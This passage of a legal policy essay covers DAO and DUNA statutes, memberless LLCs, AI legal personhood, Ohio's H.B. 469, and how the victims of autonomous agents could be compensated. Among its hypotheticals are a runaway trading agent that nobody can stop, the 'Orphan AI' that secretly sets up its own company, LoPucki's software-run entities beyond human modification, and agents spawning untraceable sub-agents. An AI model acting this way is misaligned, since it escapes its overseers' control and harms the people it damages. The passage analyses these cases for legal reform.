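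The amendments also required human control, and that requirement is still in the 2026 text of Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114. A DAO must dissolve when it "is no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". It must also dissolve if all its members have withdrawn, it no longer has a lawful purpose, or it has failed for a year "to approve any proposals or take any actions". Members can also vote to dissolve it.

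The human-control rule doesn't ban operatorless agents, because it applies to the company and not to the company's software. A developer who is the only member of an LLC controls it in the ordinary sense, since the developer can sign contracts for it and vote to close it, even if its agent runs in sealed hardware and the developer can't stop it. The rule that smart contracts must be open to updates doesn't clearly prevent this either, because the statute defines a smart contract as code that relies on a blockchain, and a language model on a rented server doesn't fit that definition well.

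The statute also does not define control or require the company to name the person who has it. A victim who wanted to prove that nobody was in control would have to investigate in much the same way as one trying to identify an operator.

The rule on a year's inactivity is even less useful against a runaway agent. If a trading agent's actions count as the company's own, the company never becomes inactive, because the agent acts all day. The rule would apply to a cautious DAO that held its treasury for a year without voting, but might not apply to an agent that kept trading after everyone had forgotten about it. A court could decide that only human decisions count, but the words "take any actions" don't suggest that.

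If a company has no humans left, nobody can file the statement of intent to dissolve that the law requires. The 2022 amendments address this by letting "any interested party" ask a court to dissolve the company, which the court must do if it finds that one of the statutory grounds exists. The statute doesn't define an interested party, but a victim with an unpaid judgment has a good argument for being one. Dissolution alone doesn't transfer any money. A receiver could collect the company's property and pay its creditors, but would need the wallet's private key to collect ether.

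### Wyoming's nonprofit alternative, the DUNA

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) created a second form, the DUNA, mainly for large groups that don't want to set up an LLC. A DUNA needs at least 100 members who share a nonprofit purpose and choose to form under the act. Their agreement doesn't have to be in writing, since a court can infer it from their conduct.

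A DUNA may make profits but must use them for its purpose and can't pay dividends. It can pay reasonable compensation for services, including voting, and it can buy back membership interests. A developer who wanted a share of the trading agent's profits would therefore need a different type of entity, although a generous salary might have a similar effect.

The DUNA is a legal entity separate from its members. Members and administrators aren't liable for its contracts or torts merely because of their position, and a judgment against the DUNA isn't a judgment against them. Administrators carry out tasks at the members' direction. A DUNA doesn't have to appoint administrators, and if it has none, the act doesn't treat its members as administrators. Amendments that took effect on 1 July 2026 confirm that an administrator needn't be a member, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act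 No. 21, Senate* (2026).

A DUNA can be much harder to find than a Wyoming LLC. It can register an agent to accept legal papers but doesn't have to. If it has neither a registered agent nor an administrator whom victims can serve, they can serve any member. But it doesn't have to keep a list of its members, who may be known only by their wallet addresses. Victims could easily end up asking a judge for permission to serve it through a forum or chat box, as the CFTC did.

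The act also lets a DUNA use code that nobody can change, which Wyoming forbids its DAO companies from doing, and it has no rule about human control. The 100-member minimum is supposed to ensure that a real group is behind the association. One developer with 100 wallets would still count as one member, but without a membership list, a victim would have trouble proving that one person held all the wallets.

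Some DUNAs set money aside. In September 2025, holders of Uniswap's governance token voted to form one called DUNI and voluntarily allocated about $16.5 million in tokens for past taxes and possible legal costs. The fund is mainly meant to protect the organisation and its members.

Two more states adopted the form in 2026. Alabama's governor signed its law on 1 April, and it takes effect on 1 October 2026, according to The Block's *Alabama governor signs bill creating legal framework for DAO-like nonprofit entities* (2026). The Alabama Legislature's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Law* (2026), like Wyoming's law, lets an association choose whether to appoint someone to accept legal papers. West Virginia Code's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* requires the appointment and gives the association ten business days to replace an appointee who resigns.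 Making the appointment compulsory is a small change that would spare victims much of the trouble of finding a DUNA.

### Utah, the Marshall Islands and the other statutes

Vermont acted before Wyoming, with a 2018 law that lets an LLC register as a "blockchain-based" company if it relies on a blockchain for a material part of its business. The company must describe how it uses the blockchain and how it will respond to security breaches. Tennessee's 2022 law closely resembles Wyoming's first version. ArentFox Schiff's *Utah “DAOs” and Don’ts* notes that all three states used the LLC and that Utah was the first to create a separate type of legal entity for DAOs. New Hampshire passed a similar law in 2024.

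Utah's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act* (2023), in force since January 2024, requires much more of founders than Wyoming's law does. At least one organiser must be a human who gives a name and street address, though that person can ask the state to keep both out of the public record. The DAO must also name a legal representative, an individual who handles tasks that can't be done on a blockchain. Its code must be public and have passed a security review.

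Utah is also unusual in that, if a DAO refuses to comply with a judgment, the members who voted against complying may owe the money in proportion to their voting rights. If a DAO refused to pay a $2 million judgment, a member with 5% of the votes who had voted to refuse could owe $100,000, while a member who had voted to pay would owe nothing. This answers much of the small voter's objection to partnership liability, because members can protect themselves by voting to comply. The rule wouldn't make members pay if the DAO's wallet was empty or nobody could use its key, since nobody would have voted to refuse.

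A separate Utah rule applies when a bug or an attack disables a DAO or fundamentally changes how it works. Members keep their limited liability, but whoever deployed or upgraded the DAO may be liable if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Leaving out a spending cap might not count as gross negligence.

The Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* creates the best record of who is behind a DAO. At formation and every year afterwards, the company must report anyone who holds at least 25% of the membership or voting rights. If nobody holds that much, it must report whoever has effective control. The report includes the person's legal name, date of birth, address and passport number, and every wallet they hold that is connected to the DAO. Deliberately giving false details is illegal, and the government must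 keep the information for at least five years after the DAO dissolves.

An investigator could answer several questions with a list that connects a passport to a wallet address. But the reports go to the government's registrar, and the act doesn't give victims a right to see them. The Marshall Islands still lets a smart contract manage the company, as Wyoming did in 2021. But if the code conflicts with the company's written documents, the documents prevail, so a written promise of human approval would have more legal force there than in Wyoming.

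| Form | Named human | Local address | Ownership record | Minimum assets | Power to dissolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | Not required | Registered agent | None filed | None | Members, or a court at an interested party's request |
| Wyoming DUNA | Not required | Optional | No member list required | None | Members or a court |
| Alabama DUNA | Not required | Optional | None filed | None | Members or a court |
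| West Virginia DUNA | Whoever signs the appointment of its registered agent | Registered agent | None filed | None | Members or a court |
| Vermont blockchain-based LLC | Not required | Registered agent | None filed | None | Ordinary LLC rules |
| Tennessee decentralized organization | Not required | Registered agent | None filed | None | Much as in Wyoming's 2021 act |
| Utah DAO | An organiser and a legal representative | Registered agent | None filed | None; the act rules out a minimum | Ordinary LLC rules where the by-laws are silent |
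| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | Owners of 25% or more, or whoever has control | Registered agent | Report to the registrar, with passport numbers and wallets | None | Members, the registrar or a court |

The column on minimum assets matters most to someone with a $4,000 loss, because a developer could meet every other requirement in the table and still leave the victims with a judgment against a company with no assets to pay it.

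### American CryptoFed and the SEC

No official count of registered DAOs appears to be public, though Utah Business' *Utah leads out with DAO-recognizing legislation* quotes a supporter of Utah's law: "a lot of DAOs rushed to Wyoming". Few legal actions have tested registered DAOs, and no reported judgment appears to have made one pay for harm to strangers. The best-known official action is the SEC's dispute with American CryptoFed DAO LLC.

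American CryptoFed registered in Wyoming on the day the statute took effect. It planned a currency called Ducat that would avoid inflation, and a governance token called Locke. In September 2021 it filed forms with the SEC to register both tokens as securities, while arguing that they weren't securities.

In November 2021 the SEC began proceedings over the first of these filings. It alleged that American CryptoFed had left out required information, including audited accounts, and made misleading statements. A year later it started a second proceeding to block registration of the planned token sale.

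When the SEC tried to stop the registration of American CryptoFed's tokens, nobody had to argue about whether a DAO could be a party, because American CryptoFed had a registered name, a Wyoming address and officers who answered on its behalf. But registration in Wyoming didn't excuse it from federal disclosure rules. We can learn little about compensation from the case, because the SEC wasn't seeking money for anyone. The case also didn't test whether limited liability would protect the members.

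### Who receives the papers and who pays

A registered agent accepts legal papers for a company and forwards them. Many are commercial firms that represent thousands of companies, often for less than $200 a year each. They don't manage these companies, usually can't stop their software and aren't liable for their debts. If a registered agent forwards the 500 victims' complaint to an email address that nobody reads, the victims can still get a default judgment, but the software keeps running.

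Wyoming requires registered agents to keep a contact on file for each company they represent, and victims can ask a court to make an agent disclose it. But the contact may be another hired firm.

Utah's legal representative is closer to what victims need, since the law requires an individual who can carry out the DAO's business outside the blockchain. But the representative can't be personally liable for acts on the DAO's behalf, and the statute doesn't require them to have a copy of the key or the power to shut down the software. The DAO could grant both in its by-laws. A representative with a key could at least obey a court order to pay, even without owing the money personally.

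A federal law briefly went further in identifying owners. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies registered with a state to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, meaning the people who owned at least 25% of the company or had substantial control over it. The reports included their names, dates of birth, addresses and identity document numbers. A typical DAO LLC was covered, but a DUNA that formed without filing anything with a state had a good argument that it wasn't. P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* quotes the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which promoted the DUNA, as saying that the structure "protects DAO member privacy from the federal government".

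In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. The requirement now applies only to companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state, and even they don't have to report owners who are US persons. A Wyoming DAO LLC therefore doesn't have to report its owners to FinCEN.

The exemption hurts private victims less than it hurts regulators and prosecutors. Victims never had access to FinCEN's database, so the reports could have helped them only if an investigator with access took up their case. Regulators and prosecutors could have used the reports to trace a company's name to a human without a subpoena. Even under the old rule, though, a report of who owned a company didn't establish who could change its agent's code, and a DAO with thousands of small token holders might have had nobody above the 25% threshold.

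### Whether an AI agent fits these forms

An AI agent can't register one of these entities by itself or become a member. *Formation, Articles of Organization and Other Filings*, part of Wyoming's general LLC statutes, requires at least one "person" to sign the first articles. The DUNA act defines a person as an individual, a company, a government body or some other legal entity, and software is none of these. An agent could fill in the forms and pay the fee, but the filing would be valid only if a person signed the articles. If an agent's wallet held governance tokens, the member would be the person or company that owned the wallet.

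The statutes are also designed for groups of people who make decisions together. Their rules on quorums, voting rights and how members leave have little to do with one developer and one trading agent. Utah defines "decentralized" as decision-making spread among several persons, so that developer couldn't honestly register there without finding others to share control. The DUNA's 100-member minimum also excludes the developer.

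That leaves forms that accept a single member, such as Wyoming's DAO LLC. The developer could form one, make it the owner of the wallet and list the smart contracts that the agent uses to run the company. An ordinary LLC would serve much the same purpose with less paperwork, but it wouldn't have to identify its contracts publicly, keep them open to updates or remain under human control. A developer who wants victims to have someone to sue might choose the DAO LLC because of these extra duties, but one who mainly wants limited liability has no reason to accept them.

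Because registration is voluntary, it tends to attract people who were already willing to use their names. Anonymous deployers, whom victims most need to find, can skip it and lose only limited liability, which matters little to someone nobody can identify. States could require exchanges or hosting companies to ask for proof of registration before serving an agent, but none of these statutes does so.

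A DAO statute is most useful for agents that groups run openly. A group with an agent, a treasury and real voters can register in Wyoming or Utah, and anyone the agent harms will know whom to sue. Wyoming's law requires the company to dissolve once its last member has withdrawn, even if the agent keeps earning. A founder who wants an agent's company to outlive its human members would need another legal form.

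## Companies with no human members and legal personhood for agents

Since 2014, legal scholars have debated whether an ordinary LLC, unlike a Wyoming DAO company, could continue with no members and a program making its decisions. The company would own the wallet, sign the contracts and be the defendant in any lawsuit. A legislature could also make the agent itself a legal person. The European Parliament suggested this in 2017, and several American states have since ruled it out. Either way, the 500 victims would have a defendant to sue even if the developer had disappeared, but there might be no human to obey a court order or add money to the wallet.

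### How to build a company that a program runs

The law professor Shawn Bayern started the argument with *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Bayern imagined a network of vending machines whose software earns bitcoin and pays people to restock them. The software's creator could put it inside an LLC so that it could also own property and answer lawsuits. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

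1. A person, the founder, registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs it, under which it must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program's equipment, and any intellectual property rights in the program, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

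The company is already a legal person, and its operating agreement turns the program's outputs into the company's decisions without making the program a legal person. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, as long as a court can verify its outputs.

If the trading agent's developer had followed these steps and put the wallet in the company's name, the company would own the $400,000 and owe the victims whatever a court awarded. As Bayern acknowledges, the developer might still be liable for their own carelessness, so a selfish developer has little reason to set up an LLC. Bayern suggests that future statutes could give developers a reason by treating harm from the software as the company's wrong and not the developer's. That would also let developers avoid liability cheaply, since none of the four steps requires the company to have any money.

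Bayern also suggests an approach that is better for victims, in which a state could allow these companies if they pay an annual fee, give courts a digital way to serve papers and satisfy any judgment against them. The state could cancel the registration of a company that didn't pay, although the agent might keep running.

Bayern describes a variant with two companies, in case a statute requires an LLC to have members. The founder forms both, gives each an operating agreement that defers to a program, has each admit the other as a member, and then withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, and neither has a human member. Corporation statutes typically stop companies that own each other from voting those shares, but LLC statutes generally don't, and neither company would need to vote anyway.

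A third design keeps human members but makes them powerless. An LLC could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, and require 990 of them to approve any change. If it paid 20 of them a little more to promise to vote no, that would leave at most 980 yes votes, 10 too few for the members to stop the company's agent. A law that only requires companies to have members wouldn't prevent this.

### Whether the statutes allow it

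The main obstacle to the first design is dissolution. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York allows 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement. Bayern argues that the 90-day rule is only a default. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the list includes court-ordered dissolution for fraud or illegality but not dissolution for lack of members. A founder could therefore write an agreement that lets the company go without members forever.

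Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, disputed this in a series of blog posts and a 2019 article, and Bayern's essay is a reply to them. Scherer pointed out that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and concluded that a company without members stops being an LLC. LLC statutes also refer throughout to members and managers, which suggests that legislatures expected LLCs to have them. More broadly, Scherer argued that courts would reject the result as absurd, even if a statute's wording seemed to allow it.

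Bayern answers that a definition doesn't override a statute's working provisions, and that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires". Virginia lets an LLC form with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The uniform act permits "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one. A dissolved company also continues to exist while it winds up, which can take years, and during that time it can still own property and go to court.

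Bayern responds to the absurdity objection by asking who would bring the case and what they would want. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Cancelling the sale would do no obvious good, and the neighbours have lost nothing they could sue over.

The example is convenient because nobody has been hurt. A judge with 500 unpaid victims in court would have a much better reason to dissolve the company. The victims would want a receiver to take over the company and pay its debts, not a ruling that it had never existed, because the company owns the wallet. Scherer's reading, under which the company must soon wind up, therefore suits them better than one that lets it trade indefinitely.

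Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But the gaps in membership that these statutes allow, such as when a shelf company has not yet been sold or a family is settling who inherits, normally end when a person takes over. Reading the statutes to allow a permanent gap is a big step, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, reads the uniform act much as Bayern does, yet calls companies without human managers "likely prohibited". LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, finds the memberless version questionable but accepts that the two-company version works.

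Bayern's practical point is harder to answer. Approval of memberless companies by one state would be enough, because American courts generally decide disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. Operating agreements are also private, so outsiders may never learn that a company has no members, and a founder could even file a false name.

### English, German and Swiss law

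European company law makes it harder to have a company with no human members, mostly by requiring a human officeholder. In 2017, Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined three countries in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* and found partial equivalents in each.

A German GmbH, the usual form for a small company, can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting its own shares. Most German scholars think it can then exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves, mainly because it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that a capable program could make them, but German law requires a GmbH's directors to be human.

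Swiss companies can't own all of their own shares, and they also need a human director or managing officer. A Swiss foundation has no members and could probably run an agent for the public's benefit. But the government requires at least three human trustees and supervises the foundation permanently.

In the United Kingdom every company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) needs only two members, both of which can be companies. The members can agree that a program's acts count as the partnership's own. If both members then withdrew at once, no rule would close the LLP automatically. A member who lets an LLP run for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but this LLP would have no members. Bayern and colleagues still expect such an LLP to be unstable. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could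 eventually strike it off for failing to file accounts. Since November 2025, the UK has been phasing in identity checks for company directors and the people who control companies.

The Swiss rules could help victims most. Bayern and colleagues warn that a director who leaves every decision to a program may be liable for those decisions as if they had made them. That gives the director a strong reason to watch the agent, and victims can find the director's name in a public register.

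### LoPucki's case against software-run companies

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, worries that a company could give a harmful program a cover identity. LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity if a program makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the program. From outside, it would look like any other business. Its employees could open bank accounts, meet customers and appear in court for it, and it could form more companies for other programs to control. LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime, where their advantage over human rivals is greatest, because they are harder to catch and are not deterred by prison or death.

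LoPucki also argues that legislatures can't easily ban companies run by software. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else while remaining under the first place's company law. Governments compete for fees from registered companies, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. If one state banned companies run by software, their founders would register in another, and the first state would lose income without stopping the companies from operating.

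A ban would also be hard to enforce, because registries often don't know who controls a company. LoPucki cites an experiment in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

Events since 2018 partly support LoPucki's pessimism. LoPucki cited an estimate that a bill requiring companies to disclose their owners had a 1% chance of passing. Congress later passed such a law, but FinCEN has since exempted American companies from it. Competition also hasn't removed every restriction. Fagan notes that the directors of American corporations must still be human, although a founder can avoid this rule by choosing an LLC.

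An agent that needs only computing power and cryptocurrency can already do without a company, as an agent with no operator would. Registering a company would mainly help it get things like bank accounts, premises and staff. It would also give victims a named defendant to sue and an address at which to serve legal papers.

### Orphan AI

Bayern's designs need a human founder, but an agent might try to set up a company by itself. In Fagan's hypothetical, Parent, Inc. builds a program called Orphan AI to find inventions that could link existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI uses discoveries that nobody has yet filed to make medical diagnostic software. It sells the software through a company it has formed, Orphan, Inc., which keeps the profits.

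Fagan thinks the scheme would fail today because a program can't form a corporation without legal persons to oversee it. If the law changed to allow this, Fagan would apply accession, the property rule that gives a cow's owner its calf, and award Orphan, Inc. and everything it earned to Parent. Fagan argues that Parent would otherwise invest less in building useful agents. The law could also make Parent strictly liable for what Orphan AI did, even if Parent couldn't have foreseen it.

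This only works if someone can trace the agent to Parent. Fagan proposes two rules for agents that nobody can trace. An agent confined to one firm's private servers would belong to that firm. An agent in a public cloud would belong to whoever first got decrypted access to it and took custody, much as a hunter owns a wild animal after catching it. If the agent was worth less than the effort of capturing it, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

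The 500 victims might do badly under the second rule. Nobody would want the wallet if its $400,000 in assets came with up to $2 million in claims against the trading agent. But if the finder took the wallet free of those debts, the victims would lose money they might otherwise collect. It would be better to let the victims claim first and pay the finder a fixed reward, as maritime law does for people who salvage a ship's cargo. No rule of this kind would work if the wallet's key were in sealed hardware that nobody could open.

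### Making the agent itself a person

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm from robots. One was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The best argument for legal personhood for agents is that it could help victims collect money an agent already holds. At present, the victims of an agent with no operator may have to establish who owns its wallet before they can collect anything. If the agent were a legal person, it would own the wallet, and a judgment against the agent would apply to the wallet directly. Bayern thinks courts could go some way towards this without legislation, and sees no reason why victims shouldn't be able to sue a program in its own right if a court could seize its private keys.

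Personhood would also make it clearer who the parties to a contract are. UETA, the model statute on electronic contracts, applies to transactions between persons, so a deal with an agent that acts for nobody may lack a second party. If the agent were a legal person, it would be that party, and a seller would know whom to sue for an unpaid bill.

Supporters can also appeal to fairness. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, an agent with its own assets could compensate the victims without anyone blaming a careful developer. Lawrence Solum, who asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, suggested that insurance could cover an AI that was unable to pay for its mistakes.

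Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant responded to the Parliament in 2017, arguing that people could use electronic persons as liability shields and that victims might have no effective way to hold the robots themselves to account. (Grant had also worked with Bayern on the study of European company law, in which they took no position on whether software-run companies were desirable.) In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal. They argued that the comparison with companies fails because humans represent and direct a company.

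The most serious problem with legal personhood for agents is that it could shield deployers from liability. A deployer could give an agent a small balance, launch it as a separate legal person and tell victims to sue the agent. Founders can already do something similar with a thinly funded company, but a company normally has directors or managers whom a court can question and, if they broke the law, punish.

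It is less clear whether punishment would deter an agent. LoPucki argues that nobody can meaningfully hold algorithmic entities responsible. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems with rights to own property and make contracts would have more to lose from conflict with humans. A trading agent that has to grow its holdings might avoid conduct that leads to large fines, if it expects to be caught. But it could also move its money out of reach. Fagan warns that an agent with legal personality could create other agents that nobody can trace to it, have them do its work and secretly collect their income.

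Lawmakers could avoid the liability shield by keeping the deployer liable alongside the agent. Personhood would then do little except determine who owns the wallet, which a statute could do more simply by assigning it to the deployer. The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

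### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. None of these laws was mainly about AI. Idaho's also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment, and Utah's covers bodies of water, plants and the weather. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* traces later bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri to Utah's wording. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, in a case that was still pending in June 2026.

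Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". There appears to be no published report that the bill has become law, and in June The Regulatory Review counted only the three earlier states as having enacted such a law.

Ohio's House Bill 469 was also pending in June. On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state still had no substantial AI regulation and that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline. If they do, the bill will lapse with the 2025–2026 session, and someone will have to reintroduce it.

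The Regulatory Review objects that these laws permanently settle a scientific question about AI consciousness, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. But consciousness hardly matters for liability. Companies aren't conscious, and the law made them persons because it was useful. Banning AI personhood alone also doesn't prevent Bayern's designs, because the legal person in them is the company.

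### What Ohio's bill would change

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company, or to any "similar role". A court could apply "similar role" to an operating agreement that hands every decision to a program. The bill doesn't specify who would run the company afterwards, and if the company came from another state, an Ohio court might apply that state's law to its management.

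The liability section could help victims more than anything available to them now. It makes the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for "any direct or indirect harm" from it. The bill defines an owner as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys, operates or otherwise has authority over the system. The section doesn't mention fault, and it isn't limited to injuries or damaged property. Read literally, it would require the trading agent's developer to pay the 500 victims their full $2 million without proof of carelessness, despite the usual rule against recovering purely financial loss.

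A court might not read it literally. Another section provides that inadequate supervision "may constitute negligence", which would be redundant if owners were liable for all harm anyway. A developer who had given up control before the harm would also argue that they no longer directed or employed the agent. The victims would reply that the agent was still following the developer's instruction to grow its holdings.

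The bill would also make it easier to collect from the people behind a company. Victims could pierce the veil if someone deliberately underfunded an AI company to avoid paying damages, or used a company to obscure or deflect liability. They could also do this if a parent company or key stakeholder directly controlled risky decisions while hiding behind layers of companies. Under Wyoming's statute, underfunding alone isn't enough to pierce the veil.

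The property section prevents courts from recognising AI systems as legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including digital assets. Someone could object that this makes an agent's money harder to reach, because a court that can't recognise the agent's control of the wallet may be unable to connect the wallet with the harm.

The objection is mostly wrong. The section denies the agent a legal capacity, but a judge could still accept evidence that the agent's software signs the wallet's transactions. The section's next sentence attributes the agent's assets to the person responsible for the agent, so a developer who had sealed the key would find it much harder to argue that the money was no longer theirs.

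The objection is stronger when nobody can identify the developer. The bill would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable", which rules out Bayern's idea of suing the program itself. Victims could still sue an unnamed owner, as the exchange LCX sued an unnamed thief, and the government could still bring a forfeiture case against the money. Victims would lose little in practice by being unable to sue the program, because a judgment against it is worth something only if somebody can get access to its keys.

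Another flaw is that the section covers "all assets" associated with an agent, with no exception for those that belong to somebody else. If an agent took tokens from a stranger's wallet, the deployer's other creditors could argue that the tokens now belonged to the deployer and that the stranger had to share them. A court would probably reject that argument, but if Ohio's legislators try again, they could spare the stranger from having to fight it by adding a short clause that preserves other people's ownership.

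## Securing money for victims and a named person to answer

None of the DAO statutes requires an entity to have money, and a company with no human members may have nobody who can carry out a court order. Legislatures have faced both problems in driving, banking and hazardous waste, and have usually required people to set money aside, buy insurance or name someone responsible before they start. The same requirements could work for agents with wallets, but they would have to be combined because each has gaps.

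### Why people with little to lose take less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of $A$ and their agent might cause a loss of $L$. The developer spends $x$ on care, and $p(x)$, the chance of the loss, falls as $x$ rises. A developer who must pay for any loss, but can't pay more than they own, will choose the $x$ that makes this total as small as possible:

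$$x + p(x) \cdot \min(L, A)$$

Suppose that testing the trading agent and having a person check its posts would cost $50,000 and cut the chance of the $2 million loss from 10% to 5%. A developer who could pay for the whole loss would save $100,000 in expected payments, so the precautions would be worth taking. A developer with only the $400,000 in the wallet would save $20,000, and wouldn't take them if thinking only of money. The precautions become worthwhile once the developer has more than $1 million. But $1 million would leave half the loss unpaid, so it takes less money to encourage precautions than to compensate the victims.

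Limited assets also encourage people to launch agents that do more harm than good. The careless developer with $400,000 expects to pay $40,000, so the launch is attractive at any profit above that, even though the expected loss to strangers is $200,000.

These figures assume strict liability. Shavell shows the problem is smaller under negligence, because someone who takes reasonable care owes nothing. Spending $50,000 on care would then remove the whole 10% chance of having to pay, which makes it worthwhile for anyone with more than $500,000, but still not for the developer with $400,000.

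That developer would also have little reason to buy insurance, because four-fifths of the premium for $2 million of cover would pay for losses that the developer could otherwise leave to the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that judgment-proof people will buy insurance only if a government makes it compulsory. It also cites strong evidence from environmental liability that companies with few assets behave as the model predicts.

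### What the model leaves out

In the model, victims always find whoever caused their loss. If they find an anonymous deployer only 40% of the time, taking care reduces the damages that even a rich deployer can expect to pay by only $40,000, which is less than the care costs. Requiring deployers to have more assets therefore achieves little unless someone can also identify them.

In Shavell's model, care changes the chance of a loss but not its size. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) examines the case where care changes the size but not the chance, and finds that the best policy could be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. Precautions for agents can do either, since checking posts makes a false one less likely and a quick shutdown limits the damage.

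The model also treats assets as fixed, although an agent can empty its wallet in one transaction. It assumes that the law makes the developer pay, but American courts often won't do so for purely financial loss. A bond or insurance policy that pays only what the developer legally owes won't help those victims. Any law requiring a bond or insurance would need to state that it covers strangers' financial losses.

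In a later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell doubts that compensation is the best reason for these requirements, because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver it. He cites a 2002 study in which American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. On this view, the requirements are more valuable for the care they encourage.

### A sponsor who accepts liability

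When a teenager in California applies for a driving licence, a parent or guardian has to sign the application. By signing, they accept liability, up to a limit, for the teenager's careless driving. A parent who no longer wants that responsibility can have the licence cancelled, so the teenager can't lawfully keep driving without an adult who is liable.

An agent could have a sponsor on similar terms. Shavell explains that this kind of liability puts the assets of two parties at risk instead of one. It also encourages care if the sponsor can observe the other party and insist on precautions. If the trading agent had a sponsor with $1.6 million and the victims could reach everything in the wallet, they could recover their full $2 million.

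Britain has chosen this approach for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a joint report by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. The government must check that the company has a good reputation and enough money. The scheme is not yet fully in force.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would link every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. The registry would also hold machine-readable legal terms for each agent, which software would check as the agent acts. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some agents will stay outside the system and leave testing it in practice to later research.

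Victims gain little from being able to identify a sponsor who has no money. An agent that can pay strangers to run errands, as Lobstar Wilde did, could also pay a penniless stranger to sign as its sponsor. A registry therefore has to check the sponsor's finances or require insurance. It should also check that the sponsor can stop the agent, since otherwise the sponsor can do little to prevent a loss.

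Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to own assets and trade without a human sponsor, partly because people couldn't supervise millions of them by hand. But a sponsor could be liable for an agent without supervising every payment, just as a haulage company is liable for its drivers' mistakes without sending a manager out in each lorry. On liability, Xu compares sponsors, insurance and a stake put up by the agent itself, and recommends a combination.

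### Minimum capital

A law could instead require anyone who runs an agent to have a minimum amount of money. Banks have to meet capital requirements for as long as they operate. A requirement that applies only at the start is much weaker. A German GmbH, for example, needs share capital of €25,000, but it can spend the money on its business, so creditors can't assume any is left. An agent's minimum capital would have to stay somewhere the agent couldn't spend it.

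Shavell mainly objects that a high minimum asset requirement shuts out people whose activities are worth the risk. Suppose a careful developer spends $50,000 on precautions and expects to earn $300,000 from an agent that imposes $100,000 of expected losses on strangers. The agent is worth running, but a $2 million minimum would block it if the developer had less than that. In Shavell's model, the ideal minimum is always lower than the possible loss, so some victims will not be fully compensated. Insurance can do better because the developer only has to pay the premium.

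### Bonds and stakes

A bond is money set aside to pay claims, or a surety company's guarantee to pay them. A freight broker in the United States must keep a $75,000 bond or trust fund, which truckers can claim from if the broker doesn't pay them. If a broker goes out of business owing $300,000 to truckers, the truckers have to share the $75,000.

On a blockchain, a smart contract can hold the bond, which people then usually call a stake. Victims wouldn't need the agent's private key to collect it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme that works as follows:

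1. The company that provides an agent registers a precise promise, such as that its email assistant will write only to people on a list, and deposits a reserve to back the promise.
2. Software records what the agent does. The provider publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the record on the blockchain, so that any later change to the record would be detectable.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge, along with a bond of their own.
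4. The provider sends the record to a verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and tests whether the agent broke the promise.
5. The smart contract pays valid claims from whatever is left in the reserve.

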